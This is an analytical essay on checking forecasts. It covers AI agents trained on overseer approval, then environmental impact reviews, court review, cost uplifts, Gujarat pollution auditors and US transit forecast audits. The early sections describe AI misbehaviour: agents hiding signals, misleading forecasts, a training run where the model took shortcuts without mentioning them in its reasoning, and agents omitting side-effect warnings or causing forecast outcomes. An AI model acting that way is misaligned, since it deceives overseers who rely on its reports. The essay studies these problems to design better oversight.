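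An obvious way to improve the overseer's predictions is to look at results. The researchers tried this in the loan setting. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, made the decision from each summary, and the researchers approved summaries that led to correct decisions. The hidden signals returned, because the tone of a summary influenced the second model too.

They expect a similar problem if the overseer consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. The approval should therefore depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer, although a flattering forecast can distort that judgement.

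MONA does not prevent this, because a misleading forecast takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They add that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make one-step tricks more likely. A consequence forecast is such an explanation. MONA can remove the reward for plans that corrupt later checks, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the forecast is true.

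### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer could search it for risks that the plan leaves out. This works only if training has not made the reasoning less candid. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without properly doing the task, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

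*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

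If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for telltale words would still have reported a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training on plan approvals could have the same effect on warnings. Suppose reviewers reject plans that include a warning about data loss and approve equally dangerous plans that omit it. The model can then win approval by removing either the danger or the warning, and removing the warning is usually easier. Companies that needed a forecast of clean water to open a mine could likewise change either the design or the forecast.

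### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A developer who measures what happened can reward accuracy directly, but some scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper. If a plan works with probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

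The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the website move, an honest forecast scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the 95% forecast adds 0.35², or about 0.12.

The absolute difference between forecast and result isn't a proper score, although it looks as reasonable as the squared difference. An honest 60% forecast would have an average penalty of 0.48, but forecasting 100% for the same events would lower it to 0.40. Training on this score would therefore push every forecast above 50% towards 100%.

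An agent that chooses the plan as well as forecasting its outcome could get a perfect Brier score by picking a hopeless plan and giving it no chance of success. Damani and colleagues closed this loophole for question answering by giving the model one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* honestly, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². A hopeless answer therefore averages 0, one with a 60% chance averages 0.36, and one with a 90% chance averages 0.81. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting how likely that is.

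Some proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, would leave the loophole open. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, and an honest 50% answer would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the hopeless answer's 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the text needed to answer them. The table compares their reward with one based only on whether answers were correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

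| Training reward | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was right 63% of the time, with a gap of 37 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Its stated confidence was apparently near 100% almost every time. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the gap was still 21 points on unfamiliar kinds of question, so good calibration on one kind of task does not guarantee it on another. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward and also draws on the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning.

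### Agents that learned which tasks they would fail

Answering a question takes one step, but a plan may take dozens. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the Brier score to whole tasks. At every step, the agent outputs a probability that its attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the training program scores each probability against the result.

The main experiment used a model of the same size in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and tested four variants of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

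Discrimination improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's task completion rate stayed at about 20%.

The change at the first step matters most for plan review, because a reviewer has to decide before the work begins. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's first estimate was exactly 50% every time. After training, its first estimate was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, even though it had not yet seen the result of any action.

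The agent had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Training did not measurably improve its ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second text-based game, TextWorld, this ability did improve during the first few steps. Each variant had only one training run, so the differences between variants may be chance. This evidence suggests that such training would be more useful to a manager deciding which tasks to give an agent than to a reviewer choosing between two plans for the same task.

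### What accuracy rewards leave out

A developer can reward a model for an accurate forecast only once the outcome is known. A simulated household task produces an outcome within minutes, but a forecast of acid drainage may take decades to check. Until then, the developer has little to train the model on except someone's approval of the forecast.

An agent can also improve its score by making its forecast come true. If it forecasts an 80% chance that its work will interrupt a service, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.04 if the interruption happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so it can gain 0.60 by causing the interruption. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem for the task itself because it adds a point for a correct answer, so success never scores lower than failure. To deter a harmful side effect like this interruption, the developer would need a separate penalty of more than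 0.60.

Another solution is to have a separate model make the forecast and take no part in the work. Damani and colleagues trained such a model for comparison. Its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, slightly worse than the combined model's. The drawback is having to train and run two models. But the developer could then score the forecasts on outcomes and still train the acting agent with MONA, whose approvals must not depend on outcomes.

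Neither arrangement rewards a forecast of an effect that nobody asked about. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and gives itself a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, it gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even if it also deleted a colleague's only backup.

The developer could ask the agent to list possible side effects and give a probability for each. But if each listed effect adds its Brier score to the agent's total, where lower is better, the agent does best by listing nothing. When there is a 30% chance of losing the backup, an honest warning adds 0.21 to the total on average, while leaving it out adds nothing. The developer can correct this by scoring each omitted effect as a forecast of 0%. Leaving out the warning then adds 0.30 on average, so the agent does better to include it. But this works only if someone checks the backup after every run, whether or not the agent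 mentioned it, so the correction is limited to effects that someone has thought to measure.

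## Which reviews before approval caught errors?

An official deciding whether to approve a mine can't yet compare the forecast with the outcome, but can ask someone to check the forecast for errors. Such reviews do find faults. In 2025 a Dutch expert commission found essential information missing from 62 of the 68 environmental statements it checked. There is much less evidence that reviews make predictions more accurate, and the best of it concerns construction costs in Norway, not environmental effects.

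A review can change the document, the decision or the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose a reviewer notices that the statement for a quarry road leaves out bats. If specialists add a chapter on bats, the document has improved. If the agency then moves the road away from a roost, the decision has changed. To find out whether the forecast became more accurate, someone has to count bats after the road opens and compare the count with both versions of the statement. Most evaluations check only the document or the decision.

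### The Dutch expert commission

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment is an independent body set up by law. It forms a working group of experts for each case, and the authority that asked for advice still makes the decision. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (Commissie mer, 2026), counts 164 experts and 155 opinions for that year. Authorities were legally required to request 54 of the opinions and requested the other 101 voluntarily.

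The commission often recommends which effects and alternatives to study before anyone writes the statement, which can prevent omissions. For example, when The Hague was planning how to heat its neighbourhoods without natural gas, the commission told the city to study cooling as well. Residents with a system that only heats would probably buy air conditioners, which would strain the power grid. Leaving induced traffic out of a road forecast is a similar omission.

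Once a statement is written, the commission checks whether it contains the information needed to give the environment full weight in the decision. Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports that only six of the 68 statements contained it. The gaps often concerned nature, water, noise, health or landscape. Authorities can supplement a statement and resubmit it, but only three of 17 resubmitted statements were sufficient in 2025, compared with eight of 25 in 2024.

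When 91% of statements fail, an official can learn little from the overall verdict about which projects are risky and has to look at what each statement lacks. For example, the minister proposed to keep the Borssele nuclear power station open for ten more years, 20 more years or indefinitely, but the long technical studies of whether this was safe were unfinished. This gap was fundamental, and the commission concluded that nobody could yet justify a new closing date, even in outline. A reviewer can catch a gap like this before any outcome is known by checking whether the evidence behind a claim exists.

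Some evidence suggests that authorities follow the early advice. In 2025 the commission examined eight unfinished statements and had already advised on the scope of six. Five of those six clearly incorporated at least part of the advice.

All these figures describe the statement itself, which can contain every essential study and still predict the wrong result. A count of gaps also doesn't show how often authorities changed a project because of the advice. Although the commission is legally independent, the newspaper Trouw published an article in March 2025 accusing it of giving in to pressure from Schiphol airport.

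### Comments from another agency

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews other federal agencies' environmental impact statements under section 309 of the Clean Air Act of 1970. It examines every draft, recommends ways to reduce environmental harm, assesses whether the information is adequate, and posts its comments in a public database. EPA has technical staff and no stake in the project under review, such as a mine or road.

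As of January 2017, EPA also rated each draft. The lowest rating for the document was "Inadequate". According to a description published by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), this meant that the draft did not properly assess potentially significant effects or left out reasonable alternatives that could reduce them. EPA then wanted the agency to formally revise the draft and let the public comment again.

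EPA cannot veto the project under this section. If the other agency doesn't make enough changes, EPA may refer the dispute to the Council on Environmental Quality for mediation. *Section 309 of the Clean Air Act Revisited* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, counted only two referrals in the first years of the law. The small number could mean that agencies usually made enough changes to avoid a referral, or that EPA avoided open conflict with them.

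The American mine statements suggest that EPA's review under Section 309 did not reliably keep wrong forecasts out of the final documents. Section 309 was already in force when the statements appeared, yet their forecasts of clean water often proved wrong. EPA may still have objected to some of the forecasts, and its comments may have led to better liners or treatment at some mines.

### What a court can catch

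Opponents of a project can ask a federal court to decide whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the judge reads the agency's own record and normally accepts its facts. The agency can lose if it entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion.

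A court can therefore catch omissions and contradictions, but it doesn't make its own forecast. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, describes several errors that appeals courts found that year. One agency had not properly addressed scientific studies that contradicted its view. The Forest Service had left out the combined effects of two neighbouring restoration projects.

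Courts also accept shortcuts that make later audits harder. In a South Carolina case, the agencies assumed that certain species were present instead of surveying the site. The court held that they did not have to gather more data if the available information supported a reasoned analysis. The assumption may well have been cautious, but it left auditors without an initial count of the animals to compare with later counts.

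According to the Congressional Research Service, fewer than 1% of the federal actions that NEPA covers lead to lawsuits. Most actions under NEPA are routine, but large projects end up in court much more often. In one study the Service cites, 28% of selected major transport projects that needed a full impact statement faced lawsuits.

### The Seven County decision

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' reviews. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had prepared a statement of more than 3,600 pages. The Board estimated how many oil wells might follow but did not fully analyse the effects of extra drilling and refining. An appeals court cancelled the approval for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

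The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) affects forecasts in three ways:

- **Predictions.** A court must be at its "most deferential" when an agency makes a predictive or scientific judgement.
- **Omissions.** An agency need not forecast the effects of separate projects that its decision makes possible, such as housing that might someday be built near a new highway.
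- **Consequences of an error.** A faulty statement does not necessarily cancel the approval, unless there is reason to believe that a fuller one might have led the agency to reject the project.

All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but three reached it on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the Board could not lawfully have considered the drilling and refining, so a forecast of those effects could not have changed its decision.

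The majority argued that fear of lawsuits had made agencies take longer and write longer statements. If so, the threat of court review had been changing statements even when nobody sued, but longer statements are not necessarily more accurate. Xuereb (2026) disagrees with the majority in *The Price of Speed*, arguing that weaker review shifts the costs of development to other people without reducing them.

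The appeals decisions of 2025 suggest that the ruling made a difference. Danko and colleagues count 31 cases with a clear result on NEPA, which divide as follows:

| Appeals decided in 2025 | Agency won | Mixed result | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Seven County | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| After Seven County | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The agencies' share of outright wins rose from 58% to 92%. With so few cases, some of the rise could be luck. The statements themselves probably didn't improve, because agencies must have written most of them before the ruling. More probably, judges now accept faults for which they would earlier have sent a statement back. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), one appeals court wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be.

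Carlton Fields' *NEPA Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews* (2025), an article by a law firm, found that challengers still won three of the first 17 lower-court rulings on the merits. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), also by a law firm, warns that agencies may lose if they skip the analysis of cumulative effects altogether or exclude obviously adjacent projects. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that courts should still step in when an agency has missed something major or appears to have acted in bad faith.

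Even a successful challenge may leave the project unchanged. Three appeals in 2025 dealt with what should happen after an agency had broken the rules, and in all three the courts left the agency's action in force. None of these figures measures accuracy, because cases usually end long before anyone can compare the forecast with the result.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Commissions, agencies and courts all start from the proponent's document. The outside view starts from the results of other projects. Its best-known form, reference class forecasting, works like this for costs:

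1. Collect finished projects similar to the new one, with their forecast and actual costs.
2. Divide each actual cost by its forecast and put the ratios in order.
3. Choose an acceptable risk of going over budget. For a 20% risk, find the ratio that 80% of the past projects did not exceed.
4. Multiply the new forecast by that ratio. The percentage this adds is the uplift.

The UK was an early user of corrections for optimism. From 2003 the Treasury told departments in its guidance to apply them to their estimates, and in 2004 Flyvbjerg and Cowi calculated uplifts for the Department for Transport.

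| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

One of the first uses was for a planned second tram line in Edinburgh. The basic cost estimate was £255 million, and the promoters had added about 25% for surprises, bringing it to £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the city needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. If the tram was like the earlier rail projects, the promoters' reserve was too small for either.

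The budget estimate depends on which class of past projects is used for comparison. With the uplift for roads, the budget needed for an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun would have been only £337 million. A promoter could argue for using the road class because a tram runs along streets as well as on rails. The reviewer should therefore choose the class, preferably before seeing the budget each one gives.

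An uplift that leaves each project with a 50% risk of overrun can also be too small for a whole programme. Bridges and tunnels need a 23% uplift for an even chance of staying within budget, but their average overrun in Flyvbjerg's data was 34%, because a few had very large overruns. A government that adds 23% to the estimate for each of 50 bridges should expect about half of them to stay within budget and the programme as a whole to overspend.

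It is harder to tell whether the uplifts improved British estimates. A larger budget shrinks overruns even if nobody has learned to forecast better. A proper test would check whether about 80% of projects stayed within budgets set for a 20% risk of overrun, and whether the errors became less scattered. Edinburgh's tram system, opened in 2014, was shorter than planned and cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million. One project cannot settle the question, since one in five projects should overrun a budget set at that risk.

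A generous budget may also encourage spending. If the managers of a rail line know they have 57% more than the estimate, they have less reason to resist expensive changes. The final cost then matches the uplifted forecast partly because the uplift led to more spending.

### Does a uniform uplift change anything?

Eliasson and Fosgerau correctly object that a uniform uplift leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, but it can change how many projects the government picks. For example, a government with £300 million could fund three rail lines forecast to cost £100 million each, but any uplift to those forecasts would put the three lines over budget.

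| Line | Forecast benefits | Benefits per pound of cost | After a 40% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £180 million | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| B | £150 million | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| C | £120 million | 1.20 | 0.86 |

Without the uplift, the government approves all three lines. If overruns are typical, the lines cost £420 million and the government runs out of money during construction. With the uplift, it approves A and B for £280 million and drops C, which would cost more than it is worth. The uplift doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the budget realistic.

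Applying different cost uplifts to different classes of project can also change how projects rank. A road with benefits of £1.50 per pound of cost falls to £1.30 after a 15% uplift, while a rail line with £1.70 falls to £1.21 after a 40% uplift, which puts the road ahead of the rail line.

### Outside cost reviews in Norway

Since 2000, Norway has required an external review of large state projects, originally those above 500 million kroner, before parliament funds them. The Ministry of Finance selects the consultants who do the review, so they don't depend on the agency that wants to build. They examine the plans, make their own cost estimate and calculate two figures. The final cost has a 50% chance of staying below the lower figure, called P50, and an 85% chance of staying below the higher one, P85.

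Parliament usually sets the spending limit near P85, but the agency in charge must work within a budget near P50 and needs permission to use the rest. This reduces the temptation to spend a generous reserve. Since 2005 there has also been an earlier review of whether the project is the right solution at all, held while the government can still choose another one.

About 80% of completed projects stayed within parliament's limit, according to the Concept research programme in Trondheim, which studies the scheme with funding from the Ministry of Finance. That is close to the intended 85%, so the upper estimates were fairly well calibrated. In this case someone compared the reviewed forecasts with what happened, unlike in the Dutch and American reviews of environmental statements.

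This doesn't show how much the review contributed. Norwegian agencies may have been improving their estimates anyway, and no comparable group of projects went without a review. The comparison also starts from the estimate that parliament saw. If a road's estimate had already risen from 1 billion kroner to 2 billion by then, that increase does not count as an overrun. A road can also finish within budget but carry half the expected traffic, so an accurate cost estimate doesn't show that the traffic forecast was accurate.

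### A range around a new forecast

A reviewer can use past forecast errors to estimate a range of outcomes without modelling the project. Suppose an agency has built nine similar rail lines, and their final costs were between 0.95 and 2.10 times the forecast. It forecasts that a tenth will cost £200 million. Multiplying that figure by the two extremes gives a range of £190 million to £420 million.

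If the tenth line is comparable to the other nine, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It falls outside the old range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so the range should contain the final cost eight times out of ten. With *n* past projects, the chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so an agency needs 19 past projects for a 90% range and 39 for a 95% range.

With a large database, the reviewer can ignore the extremes. In the database of 1,291 road projects, 90% had traffic between 38% below and 37% above the forecast. For a new road with a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, the 90% range is 12,400 to 27,400. An official who would build the road only for 15,000 vehicles or more can see from this range, but not from the forecast alone, that a fairly ordinary error would make building it a mistake.

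The same method works for forecasts that are either right or wrong. If a new American metal mine is forecast to have a low impact on surface water after mitigation, a reviewer could note beside the forecast that ten of 17 similar forecasts failed. With so few mines, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, but even a 40% failure rate would be a strong reason to ask for better evidence about the liners.

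Ranges like these fail when conditions change for many projects at once. In 2005, a reviewer relying on the older roads in the database would have expected the next traffic forecasts to be too low, but the recession soon made many of them too high.

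## Which checks after approval improved forecasts?

A reviewer can put a range around a new forecast only if someone has recorded how earlier projects turned out. The company being checked often supplies that record or pays the people who do. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat found that such records could be badly wrong, and that changing how the checkers were hired and paid removed about 80% of the false ones. The evidence that checks after approval improve later forecasts is weaker. The longest series, for American rail and bus lines, seems to show a large improvement, but much of it may come from a change in what the auditors measured.

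### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to send the state regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water. Under the original system, plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. For most plants, that was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

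Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
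3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated the auditors' readings at some of the plants still under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for dust, but the engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings were concentrated just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

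| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that almost 85% of readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while the engineers found that 56% were. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

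Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such trials, gives the reduction as 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

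The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator treated them most severely. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

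The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors got a higher fee without repeat readings, for example, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

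In 2015 the state began assigning auditors at random everywhere, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice. J-PAL's account of the expansion doesn't include a new measurement of accuracy, so whether the improvement lasted is uncertain. Duflo and colleagues had warned that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might start colluding with the auditors.

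### What carries over to forecasts

The trial covered reports of present pollution, not forecasts. An engineer can repeat a dust reading ten days later, but nobody can check a forecast of acid drainage that soon. The trial therefore doesn't show that consultants would predict more accurately if an agency assigned and paid them.

The lesson applies more directly to the measurements used to judge a forecast. Suppose each plant under the old system had submitted an impact statement forecasting that its dust would stay within the limit. An auditor who relied on the plants' own reports would have found 93% of the forecasts correct, but only 41% would have been correct by the engineers' readings. Prediction audits that depend on the proponent's data could contain similar errors, although the trial doesn't show how common they are elsewhere.

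Duflo and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in India's environmental impact assessments. They quote a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report". Random assignment and payment from a central fund could reduce a consultant's wish to please the proponent. The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. An agency could hold back part of the consultant's fee until it had a year of traffic or noise data, but for slow effects the consultant would have to wait decades for the money.

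### Canada's duty to verify predictions

Canadian law defines a follow-up programme as one that verifies the accuracy of an impact assessment and determines whether the mitigation works. When the government approves a project despite significant harmful effects, it sets legally binding conditions that include a follow-up programme. The proponent designs and runs the programme and normally reports every year.

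The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Guidance for Proponents* advises companies to make their predictions measurable, which would prevent many of the vague forecasts that earlier auditors could not judge. It also tells companies to rate each prediction's accuracy as high, moderate or low and to explain any difference from the results.

One of the guide's invented examples shows how much judgement this leaves to the company. A company predicts that the abundance and size of a fish species in a lake will stay within their natural ranges. Abundance does, but the size measurements are 10% above the range. The company rates its prediction as moderately accurate, attributes the difference to a temporary disturbance probably unrelated to the project, and expects no lasting harm. That may be right, but a company hiding a real effect could give the same explanation. As in Gujarat's old system,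 the party with the most to lose from a bad result reports it. The Canadian regulator could reduce the risk by having someone else repeat a random sample of the measurements.

Monitoring can end once the results have consistently confirmed a prediction. This is reasonable for construction noise but risky for effects that take decades to appear. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders, Arts and colleagues, 2024), published by the International Association for Impact Assessment, recommends a stricter test. Monitoring of a harmful effect should stop only when someone has established that the effect will not occur, not just because it hasn't been detected so far.

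The duty to verify predictions is also meant to help future projects. The Canadian agency expects standardised reports to help it publish results over time and to speed up later assessments. These benefits are plausible, but the guide gives no figures showing that Canadian forecasts have become more accurate. The older audits found that much of the follow-up elsewhere never took place or collected too little data to test the predictions.

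### Correcting a project that is already running

Follow-up can also help the project itself, even if no later forecaster reads the results. In adaptive management, the company monitors an effect, compares it with values agreed in advance, and changes its mitigation if the effect reaches them. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues distinguish a threshold, the limit of acceptable harm, from a trigger, a lower value that gives warning before the effect reaches that limit.

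For the quarry road across the trout stream, the threshold might be a 20% loss of trout. Suppose the loss grows by 5 percentage points a year, and it takes two years to count the fish, agree on a remedy and build it. The loss will grow by another 10 points in that time, so the trigger can be no higher than 10%. If the company and the agency agree on 15% because it sounds like a safe margin, the loss will reach 25% before the remedy starts to work.

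The counts are also uncertain. If each has a standard error of 5 points, a true loss of 10% will show up as less than 5% about one time in six. A lower trigger would catch more of these cases, but the company would more often pay for silt traps that the stream didn't need.

Adaptive management can work only if someone can still reverse or reduce the harm. At the Grouse Creek mine, the company could still add water treatment after its drain failed. At Zortman and Landusky, monitoring can show that the water still needs treatment, but it can't put the acid-producing rock back where it was.

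Adaptive management can also fail when the planned response is too expensive. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues give the example of shutting down wind turbines to protect birds, which could make a wind farm unprofitable and give its owner a strong reason to dispute the bird count. Their guide therefore recommends discussing such limits during planning and reserving money for unforeseen measures. It also warns against using adaptive management as an excuse for poor mitigation or for approving a project before anyone has collected baseline data.

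Triggers also need enforcement, because a company that can exceed one without consequences may keep reporting that it has done so. The Gujarat results support this, since more honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that faced severe penalties. The guide proposes enforcement steps that begin with a chance to fix the problem and end in court.

The guide's recommendations come from two specialists working with a panel of 13 others, who commented on drafts in several rounds. The recommendations are experienced opinion, and the guide doesn't measure how often adaptive management prevents harm.

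Even successful adaptive management may leave forecasting unchanged. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues call changes to the project itself single-loop learning, and changes to how people assess future projects double-loop learning. If the road company adds a silt trap and the trout recover, that is single-loop learning. The next company will repeat the mistake unless its specialists learn that the first forecast was too low.

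### Before-and-after studies of transit lines

The US Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which helps cities pay for new rail and rapid bus lines, has tried to learn across projects in this way. Since 2001 it has required cities and transit agencies with large construction grants to compare their forecasts with the results, and Congress wrote this requirement into law in 2005. The local agency saves its forecasts at each stage of planning. About two years after the line opens, it compares them with the actual cost, service and passenger numbers and explains the differences.

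These studies take a long time. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight projects, only two had finished theirs. In both cases, the local agencies wrote the studies themselves, yet they reported about 30% fewer passengers than forecast and blamed overly optimistic assumptions. They may have had less reason to hide errors than a plant in Gujarat did, since the lines were already built and a low passenger count does not shut a line down.

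The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) compares the results of four rounds of audits. In the table, 100% means that a line carried exactly as many passengers as forecast.

| Audit | Lines | Average share of forecast passengers | Lines below 60% | Year the forecast was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 42% | 7 | About 20 years ahead |
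| 2003 | 19 | 67% | 9 | About 20 years ahead |
| 2007 | 18 | 72% | 7 | About 20 years ahead |
| 2020 | 27 | 92% | 2 | Opening year |

The last column makes the final jump in this apparently steady progress hard to interpret. As the agency acknowledges, forecasting passengers for the opening year is easier than forecasting them two decades ahead.

The agency's data allow a rough check, because 23 of the 27 lines had both kinds of forecast. Early passenger numbers on these lines averaged 91% of the opening-year forecast but only 55% of the long-range one. The 55% is too harsh as a final measure because passenger numbers may still grow, and the 2003 and 2007 audits allowed for such growth. But the numbers on these lines would have to rise by about a third to match the 72% in the 2007 audit. GAO reports that transit agencies expect the drop in travel since the pandemic to persist, which makes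 that growth less likely, though forecasters could not be blamed for the drop.

When these lines were competing for grants, the FTA rated them on the long-range forecast alone, and it says some local agencies treated the opening-year forecast as an afterthought. The long-range forecast was also further from the early results. Deliberate bias, the selection of projects with favorable forecasts, or the difficulty of forecasting 20 years ahead could each explain this.

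Opening-year forecasts also did not keep improving within the last audit. The 13 lines that opened by 2011 averaged 102% of their forecasts, and the 14 that opened later averaged 83%. Results for individual lines ranged from 33% to 159%, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Cost estimates also improved, though less steadily. The average overrun against early planning estimates was 77% in the 1990 audit, 21% in 2003 and 40% in 2007. One very expensive project in Puerto Rico raised the 2007 figure. Estimates were much better by the time the government signed a grant agreement, with average overruns of 7% in the 2003 audit and 6% in 2007. In the 2020 audit, about three quarters of the projects cost no more than the estimate in the agreement, but when the agreement was signed, the design was nearly complete and most of the uncertainty had gone.

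### Did publishing the errors help?

Don Pickrell's 1990 audit for the US Department of Transportation was an embarrassment for the grant programme. For *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes* (2017), Voulgaris interviewed 13 transit professionals and analysed 67 completed projects. Several interviewees remembered the audit as the reason for much closer federal supervision. One said the government responded by spending "a lot more time looking at it".

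More supervision did not immediately reveal the errors, because few people could follow the computer models behind the forecasts. *Scaling the Summit* (Voulgaris, 2019) describes how honest checking can make the errors worse. If a model predicts surprisingly few passengers, the forecaster looks for a mistake and corrects it. If it predicts surprisingly many, the forecaster may accept the good news without looking for a mistake. The corrections then raise low forecasts and leave high ones unchanged, so the average becomes too high even if the original mistakes were equally likely to be in either direction.

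The most useful remedy came partly by accident from Summit, a program the FTA introduced in 2003 to calculate how much travel time a new line would save. Congress later dropped that measure because few people understood it. But Summit also showed in detail where a model's predicted passengers came from, which one interviewee compared to "shining a light into a really dark box", and forecasters found errors that had gone unnoticed for years. Voulgaris cites a separate analysis in which forecasts were significantly more accurate for lines that opened after 2007, when the first projects planned with Summit began service.

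According to Voulgaris's figures, forecasts were too high by an average of 65% for Pickrell's ten lines and 48% for 15 rail lines completed between 2008 and 2011. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the FTA's figures, which rose from 42% to 92%. All ten of Pickrell's lines had fewer passengers than forecast, while four of the 15 later lines had more.

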